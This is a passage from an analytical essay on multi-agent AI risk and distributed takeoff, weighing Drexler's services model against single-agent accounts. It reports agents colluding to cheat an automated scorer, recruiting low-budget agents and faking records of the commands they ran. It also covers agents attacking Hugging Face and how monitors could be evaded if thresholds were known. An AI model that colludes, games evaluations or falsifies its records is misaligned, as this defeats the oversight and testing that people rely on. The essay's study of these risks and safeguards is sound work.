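Four of the five conditions were at least largely present, so in that respect the incident fits Drexler's theory. It also shows that adding more agents disrupts collusion only when all of them have to take part. These agents were searching for a way to cheat, so each extra agent was another chance to find one. And the incident casts doubt on Drexler's expectation that ordinary good practice will keep systems varied and separate. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, and it was running a huge number of copies of the same model because that is a normal way to run a test.

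It is less clear whether the agents formed a group agent. They were perhaps closer to a large conspiracy than to a single mind. They did divide up work over several days, and some gave up their own chances for what they called the collective. But the group's goal was hardly distinct from those of its members, who all wanted a passing mark. Even the leading coordinator handed out only a small share of the work, and activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

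These agents all ran on general models rather than narrow ones, including one that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and each was already pursuing a goal before it found the board. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether translators and document parsers would start to act together. But each agent had one task and a limited budget, much like a service in Drexler's sense, and the narrow assignment did not limit what the agent did to complete it.

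METR admits that its investigation also had limits. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

### Do groups behave differently from their members?

Controlled experiments can show whether working in a group changes how a model behaves. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave 12 tasks to groups of agents and to the same model working alone. In each task, a business goal conflicted with rules of conduct. The groups did better on the business goals but followed the rules less closely.

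The paper identifies two reasons. The first is compartmentalisation, meaning each agent handles only part of the job. For example, an agent writing an advertisement might never learn that another agent has found a fault in the product. The second is that agents tend to be helpful to each other, so a doubtful request may meet less resistance when it comes from a colleague. Neither requires the group to have a goal of its own, and such a group can do harm simply because no member considers the whole job.

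*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared the moral judgements of six language models alone with their judgements after discussions in pairs or groups of three. In dilemmas that involved directly harming one person to benefit a larger number, all six models found the harm more acceptable after discussion. Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for different reasons. People pay more attention to outcomes, whereas the models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial.

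A developer who tested the model on its own would have predicted the group's answers wrongly. That matters even if a more utilitarian judgement is no worse.

The critics Drexler relies on may also give in to the majority, in which case they would add little protection. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Weng, Chen and Wang in which language models adopted a group's opinion even when they would have decided better alone.

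All of these systems are general language models, mostly in very small groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) points out that the great majority of studies compare a population with a single agent. This comparison can show that groups differ from individuals, but not how behaviour changes between three agents and three thousand. The experiments so far support testing groups separately from individual agents, but not a general law that larger groups behave worse.

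### Catastrophe without a misaligned system

A network of AI systems could do great harm even if each system did what its owner wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies the ways this could happen. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) summarises the categories as miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

In miscoordination, systems share a goal but fail to achieve it, as when two emergency services both send their last ambulance to one accident and leave another without help. In conflict, the systems have different goals. Two countries' defence systems might each protect their own side as intended, yet escalate a false alarm into a war that neither government wanted. In collusion, the systems cooperate when people would prefer them to compete, as with the pricing algorithms. Hammond and his co-authors list seven factors that make such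 failures more likely, including selection pressures and the emergence of agency in groups.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower catastrophe in a 2021 essay on what he calls multipolar failure, which involves many powerful actors instead of one. In his story, companies adopt AI tools for management, and the most automated firms make the best deals. These firms increasingly trade with each other, at a speed and complexity that people can't follow. Eventually their production uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water.

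No system in Critch's story has to plan a takeover. Replacing one firm's AI with a more careful version would not help much, because a less careful competitor would take its customers. Critch thinks the danger lies in the process that connects the firms, which would continue whichever systems took part. This process is close to a harmful version of Drexler's tropisms, with people removed from it, as Ngo expected.

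The story assumes that people fail to act for a long time. AI systems that really served their owners could warn them about the water and help them negotiate an agreement. The owners might ignore the warning, since each firm gains from continuing while the others stop, and people have often failed at this kind of cooperation. But then the outcome depends at least as much on politics as on the structure of AI systems.

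### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection against harmful networks. They expect every measure to fail sometimes and hope another layer will catch the failure. If each layer misses 10 per cent of dangerous events and the layers fail independently, only one dangerous event in 10,000 will get past all four.

The first layer is the design of the market where agents deal with each other. The market would be a closed environment with monitored connections to the outside world. Agents would have identities tied to legal owners, pay fees for the burdens they impose, and deposit money they would lose if they misbehaved. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay more than one that added useful facts. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that suddenly became abnormal.

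This layer depends above all on the boundary holding. The agents at OpenAI were also supposed to be isolated, but they found each other. Tomašev and colleagues accept that every useful connection to the outside is a possible leak, and that the people who approve important actions could face more requests than they can read. Penalties also work only if agents have something to lose. In July, recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and a deposit would hardly deter such an agent.

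Competition is another problem for this layer, because safety checks take time and computing power, and careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The proposed solution is a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more. This works only if customers value the certificate and inspectors can judge the risk in advance.

The second layer requires each agent, at a minimum, to resist manipulation, respect human values, work inside its own sandbox and stop when an authorised person tells it to. These requirements are sensible, but the experiments with groups suggest that agents which pass every test alone may behave differently together. Stopping one agent may also achieve little if it has already delegated the work, so Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track every task that agents delegate.

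Monitoring is the third layer. Automated systems would watch for the signs of emerging general capability described earlier, and independent human overseers would investigate any they found. If agents knew the exact threshold for an alarm, they could stay just below it, so the threshold would have to be secret and keep changing.

Monitoring depends on accurate records. In at least 96 of the records that METR examined, about 7 per cent, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small tests, and the deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not people. But a more thorough deception would have been harder to find. Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger where agents can add entries but can't change existing ones. This would protect entries from later tampering, but it couldn't guarantee that they were true when they were made.

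The fourth layer consists of law, insurance and international agreements. When many agents contribute to some harm, it may be impossible to say which one was responsible. Corporate law offers a partial solution, because courts can hold a company liable without tracing every decision to an employee. A similar rule for AI collectives would apply List and Pettit's idea of a group agent. But someone would need enough money to pay for the harm, and a network that forms among strangers' agents may have no owner. Insurers would also have to estimate the risk of events that have never happened, and governments would have to agree on standards so that dangerous markets could not move abroad.

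Enforcing all this requires some central authority, which powerful people or the AI collective itself might capture. They could then use the safeguards as a means of control. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this tension and say that many of their measures still need to be developed.

They nevertheless think that a network may be easier to govern than a unified agent, because people can regulate and record what passes between its members, while much of what happens inside a single model is opaque. The July attack gives this some support, since investigators could reconstruct much of it from the agents' written messages. However, they did not begin reading those messages until more than two weeks after the attack ended.

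## How takeoff would differ from the single-agent picture

Safeguards help only if people have time to build them and to react when something goes wrong. That time depends on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Most accounts of takeoff describe a single machine, but takeoff would differ in several ways if the improvement came from many systems.

### One machine pulls ahead

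The classic account begins with Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines. Drexler quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Whether the explosion happens depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the return on "cognitive reinvestment". Suppose that engineers make a system 1 per cent more capable, and the system uses its extra ability to find a further improvement *k* times as large, then another *k* times as large as that, and so on. The total gain in per cent, ignoring compounding, is

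1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With *k* at 0.5 the system ends up 2 per cent better, and with *k* at 0.9 it ends up 10 per cent better. If *k* is 1 or more, the total improvement has no limit. Yudkowsky wanted both sides of the debate to write down what returns they expected, so that historical evidence could count against some of those expectations.

Bostrom's 2014 book lists several "superpowers" that a machine with a lead might use, including hacking, strategic planning and developing technology. An agent has a superpower only if it is substantially better at the task than the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same one at once. Self-improvement might produce such a lead because its gains compound. An archived blog post, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, describes how this could end in a "singleton", one agent that controls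 everything. It adds that people might not notice the early stages, because a system that improves itself may need little from outside.

### Many parts that spread

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson challenged this account in an online debate with Yudkowsky that was later published as a book. Hanson thought that a capable mind, like a rich economy, gets most of its power from a very large number of modest parts. Few teams can make every part they need, so they buy and copy parts from one another. A laboratory that finds a better training method has an advantage until its rivals reproduce the method or hire people who know it. Meanwhile, it also relies on its rivals' improvements. The whole industry might advance very quickly, but one project would struggle to outgrow all the others combined.

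A competition called the NanoGPT speedrun shows this kind of progress on a small scale. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, building on the previous record. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of a little over 4 per cent per improvement.

The speedrun is public, though, and leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, which should make their progress spread more slowly than Hanson expected. Even so, the companies' products have stayed close together. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, compared ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between answers from different models. In March 2026 Anthropic had the highest rating, at 1,503, while OpenAI was fourth with 1,481 and DeepSeek sixth with 1,424. On Arena's scale, people would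 prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent.

These ratings fit Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's. But they measure which answers people like, and they leave out any stronger tools that companies use only for their own research.

### Five differences

Drexler's model shares most features with Hanson's account, but Drexler pays more attention to how laboratories automate their work. The table compares the single-agent picture with the distributed one.

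| | Single agent | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where does improvement happen? | Inside one system that redesigns itself | In many tools, laboratories and markets |
| How fast is it? | Possibly days or weeks once the system can improve itself | As fast as the slowest necessary work allows |
| How visible is it? | Perhaps hidden until the system acts | Easier to see in new products and purchases, but not inside a secretive laboratory |
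| How many actors share it? | One | Many, unless a leader keeps its tools to itself |
| When must people do safety work? | Mostly before the system starts to improve itself | Throughout, as they learn from weaker systems |

The last difference matters most for Drexler's advice. He expects small failures to come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. He also suggests treating the automation of AI research as an early sign that AI progress is about to speed up.

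A distributed takeoff gives people more chances to see what is coming, but this is reassuring only if they have time to learn from each failure before the next, larger one. If a company is secretive, competitors who need to know about its failures may learn little from them.

### Fast, and possibly concentrated

A takeoff through many services could be fast, and it could leave power concentrated. Drexler rules out neither possibility. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he called AI services "the short path" to superintelligence, and in his 2019 report he explains how people could oversee fast research without slowing it down.

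Drexler argues that human guidance and monitoring need not slow AI research, because both can take place outside the research loop. A manager guides the work by setting goals and judging the results, and an inspector monitors it by watching how the system uses information and computing power. A researcher who has to approve every new training algorithm participates in the work and can delay it. This argument applies to basic research on algorithms and tools, while products that act in the world would still need extensive human involvement.

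Drexler is right that oversight doesn't require a person at every step. But if the loop runs a hundred times faster, an inspector who looks once a day will have a hundred times as much work to check each time. If she sees something alarming, she will have to stop the loop, which will cause a delay.

Drexler also accepts that fast progress could concentrate power. If a leading company keeps its research tools to itself and those tools speed up its research, its lead over rivals may widen. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one eight weeks behind the other. The leader is about 24 per cent more capable if capability doubles every 26 weeks, but 256 times (2⁸) as capable if it doubles every week.

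This assumes that nothing leaks from the leader to the follower, which Hanson would dispute. But if the assumption held, a company could gain one of Bostrom's superpowers using only a large collection of services. Drexler distinguishes such superpowers from "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards but which many actors could have at once. Any form of superintelligence would bring supercapabilities, but an actor would gain a superpower only if the others were far enough behind.

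### The slowest part of research

Amdahl's law also limits AI research, whether one agent or many services do it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 20 times faster. That part now takes 4.5 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 14.5 days, a speedup of 6.9 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup could never exceed 10 times.

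Making AI twice as fast would help less than extending it to more of the work. With a 40-fold speedup, the same 90 days of work would take 2.25 days, and the project would run 8.2 times faster. If AI instead did 95 days of the work at the original 20-fold speedup, the project would run 10.3 times faster. This creates a problem for the services model. Narrow services may quickly take over the tasks that are easy to separate, which makes whatever remains very valuable to automate. If the remainder is the kind of work Ngo thought could not be divided, developers will have a strong incentive to build an integrated system to do it.

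Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck like this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's AI model Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

Computing power can be another bottleneck. An experiment that occupies a data centre for a month still takes a month even if AI writes its code in an afternoon. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Additional AI researchers, whether separate services or parts of one agent, would compete for the same chips.

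The arithmetic also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But researchers might turn to questions that need fewer experiments, or let software do some of the reviewing. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power. The limit of 10 is therefore correct for the example but is not a forecast.

### When improvement sustains itself

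Even a sevenfold increase in speed would not necessarily lead to an explosion. Research could jump to a higher speed and then slow down as good ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. In their model, this happens if

(return to research) × (effect of AI on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI) > 1

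Each term is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The return to research measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. The second term measures how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and the third measures how much AI's capability grows when algorithms improve.

Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, so that they need only a third of the computing power to reach a given result. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use puts this at about a year's progress. Their figures imply that it would raise AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, by about 7 points. They also assume that research effort has to triple for efficiency to triple again the following year.

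More capable AI would supply all of that extra effort if each point on the index made AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 7-point rise would not quite double the research effort, and more people and chips would have to provide the rest.

They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The 9 per cent is a rough figure based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend running AI for research. Two of the researchers added in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even so, the model casts doubt on Good's word "unquestionably". A machine could do all of its own research and still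 improve more and more slowly if each new idea took much more effort to find than the last.

The model also allows for a short "growth spurt", which is especially relevant to narrow systems. Suppose that training an AI model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 20 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 52.5, and it can never fall below 50. Progress would look explosive to anyone who studied only the process that AI was improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making software run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

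An acceleration could also be limited to some kinds of work. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at work that is harder to verify, such as managing a hospital. There would then be rapid recursive improvement but no superintelligence, at least until the progress spread to other kinds of work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Such a takeoff could happen inside one company and would barely show up in chip sales. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic feedback loop in which AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. They expect this loop, which involves many firms as in Hanson's account, to be slower.

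The model treats AI capability as a single number and adds up everyone's research effort. Its results would be the same whether one agent or many services did the research, so we can't use them to work out which it would be.

### Automated AI research in 2026

Developments inside AI companies are more informative about the form recursive improvement takes. But they involve general language models working as agents, so they are evidence about groups of general systems under human direction, not about narrow services.

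Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. Until 2023 people wrote the code and documents themselves. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on one internal platform. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these percentages.

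The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to investigate. This is also the company's own assessment. Both reports fit Drexler's account of research becoming automated one task at a time, and neither describes a machine that redesigns itself.

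But the change from 1 to 26 per cent took only seven months, which counts against any version of the distributed picture that expects slow progress. It is also unclear whether the distributed picture would still hold as tasks get longer. An agent that leads a few days of work still delivers a bounded result, but one that leads a year-long research programme would be much more like the unified agent of the classic account.

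Software engineering shows how many agents a single person can direct. In one case, an engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The project was bounded, and its structure resembled a company with one human manager. However, engineers porting a program already know what it is supposed to do, so they have less need than researchers to decide which problem is worth solving.

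Outside tests suggest that this kind of judgement is still a weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases is a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. Still, we would expect these failures if the hardest part of research to automate is knowing what makes a result convincing.

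METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record that people had set in March 2026. It estimated that each further 1 per cent of speed took human contributors about 16 hours and cost around $2,500. The models could spend up to $10,000, but The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. The speedrun probably had few easy improvements left by its 78th record.

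Companies' figures for how much AI speeds up their work vary widely with what they measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, and a survey in which its staff estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

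Bottlenecks may explain much of the difference. If AI made coding eight times faster and changed nothing else, research would run twice as fast only if coding had taken up 57 per cent of the time. An increase in lines of code also doesn't mean an equal increase in progress, since agents may write longer programs than people would. A company can therefore automate most of its programming while its research speeds up much less than its coding.

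The number of agents doing the work doesn't determine how many actors share this progress. Anthropic's 30,000 agents can distribute the research by dividing up tasks and working in parallel, but one company owns the models, the computers and the results, and it can stop or redirect all the agents at once. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow to hundreds of thousands within a few years, nearly all of it AI.

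Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, which the company considers unlikely. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people keep control of its direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI takes over its own improvement completely. Anthropic places itself on the second path. Drexler would recognise that path, but it could leave very few people in charge of an enormous amount of work, which people also fear would happen with a single superintelligent agent.

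### Would anyone wait?

Drexler's hopes for a safe takeoff depend a good deal on what he calls "unopposed preparation", in which people use superintelligent services to build defences before any superintelligent unified agent exists.

The preparation would start with a simulated contest in which some AI services invented attacks and others designed defences against them. The simulations would favour the attackers, so that the winning defences had a wide safety margin. People would then build those defences and watch for anyone acquiring the physical means to do great harm. For example, inspectors might track the equipment needed to make a dangerous virus, without needing to know what any particular agent wanted. Drexler thinks that a world prepared this way could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that did not share human values.

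Wei Dai asked why agents would arrive any later than the services, since someone could use the services to assemble or design an agent as soon as the services appeared. Drexler argues in his report that services *can* come before agents, but Dai saw little in it to suggest that agents would come much later. He was also unconvinced by the claim that agents "offer no compelling value". If an agent could take over the world before the defences were ready, some people would see that as a compelling reason to build one quickly.

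Rohin Shah suggested that Drexler might not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services around it, in which case it could not take over. Dai replied that ordinary policing and military defence would then be enough, without special defences against agents. He guessed instead that Drexler expected agents to require a conceptual breakthrough that services did not. Shah suggested this might be because the training methods of the time produced systems that planned only over limited periods, and nobody knew how to train one to plan for the very long term. Dai answered that nobody knew how to do many of the other things that comprehensive services would require, so it was unclear why this breakthrough should come last. Shah agreed that the point was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

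Dai's objection has become stronger since then. Drexler conceded in 2023 that language models had made general agents more directly achievable. By 2026 developers were using the same models for bounded services and for agents that worked persistently towards a goal, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. At the present level of ability, services and agents have arrived at almost the same time. Superintelligent services might still arrive before superintelligent agents if very long-term planning turns out to be unusually difficult, but the history so far gives little reason to count on it.

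Part of Drexler's plan could work even if agents and services arrive together. A new agent would not have a superpower if many others already had services of similar ability, and defenders might have far more computing power than whoever built it. The outcome would then depend on whether the defences are strong enough when the first dangerous agent appears.

Physical defences are slow to build, however. Suppose a security system takes 18 months to design and another 18 to install. If AI makes the design work 20 times faster, the whole job still takes nearly 19 months. An attacker who needs only software has no such delay. Governments might also refuse to let another country's AI inspect their laboratories, in which case the preparation would be opposed.
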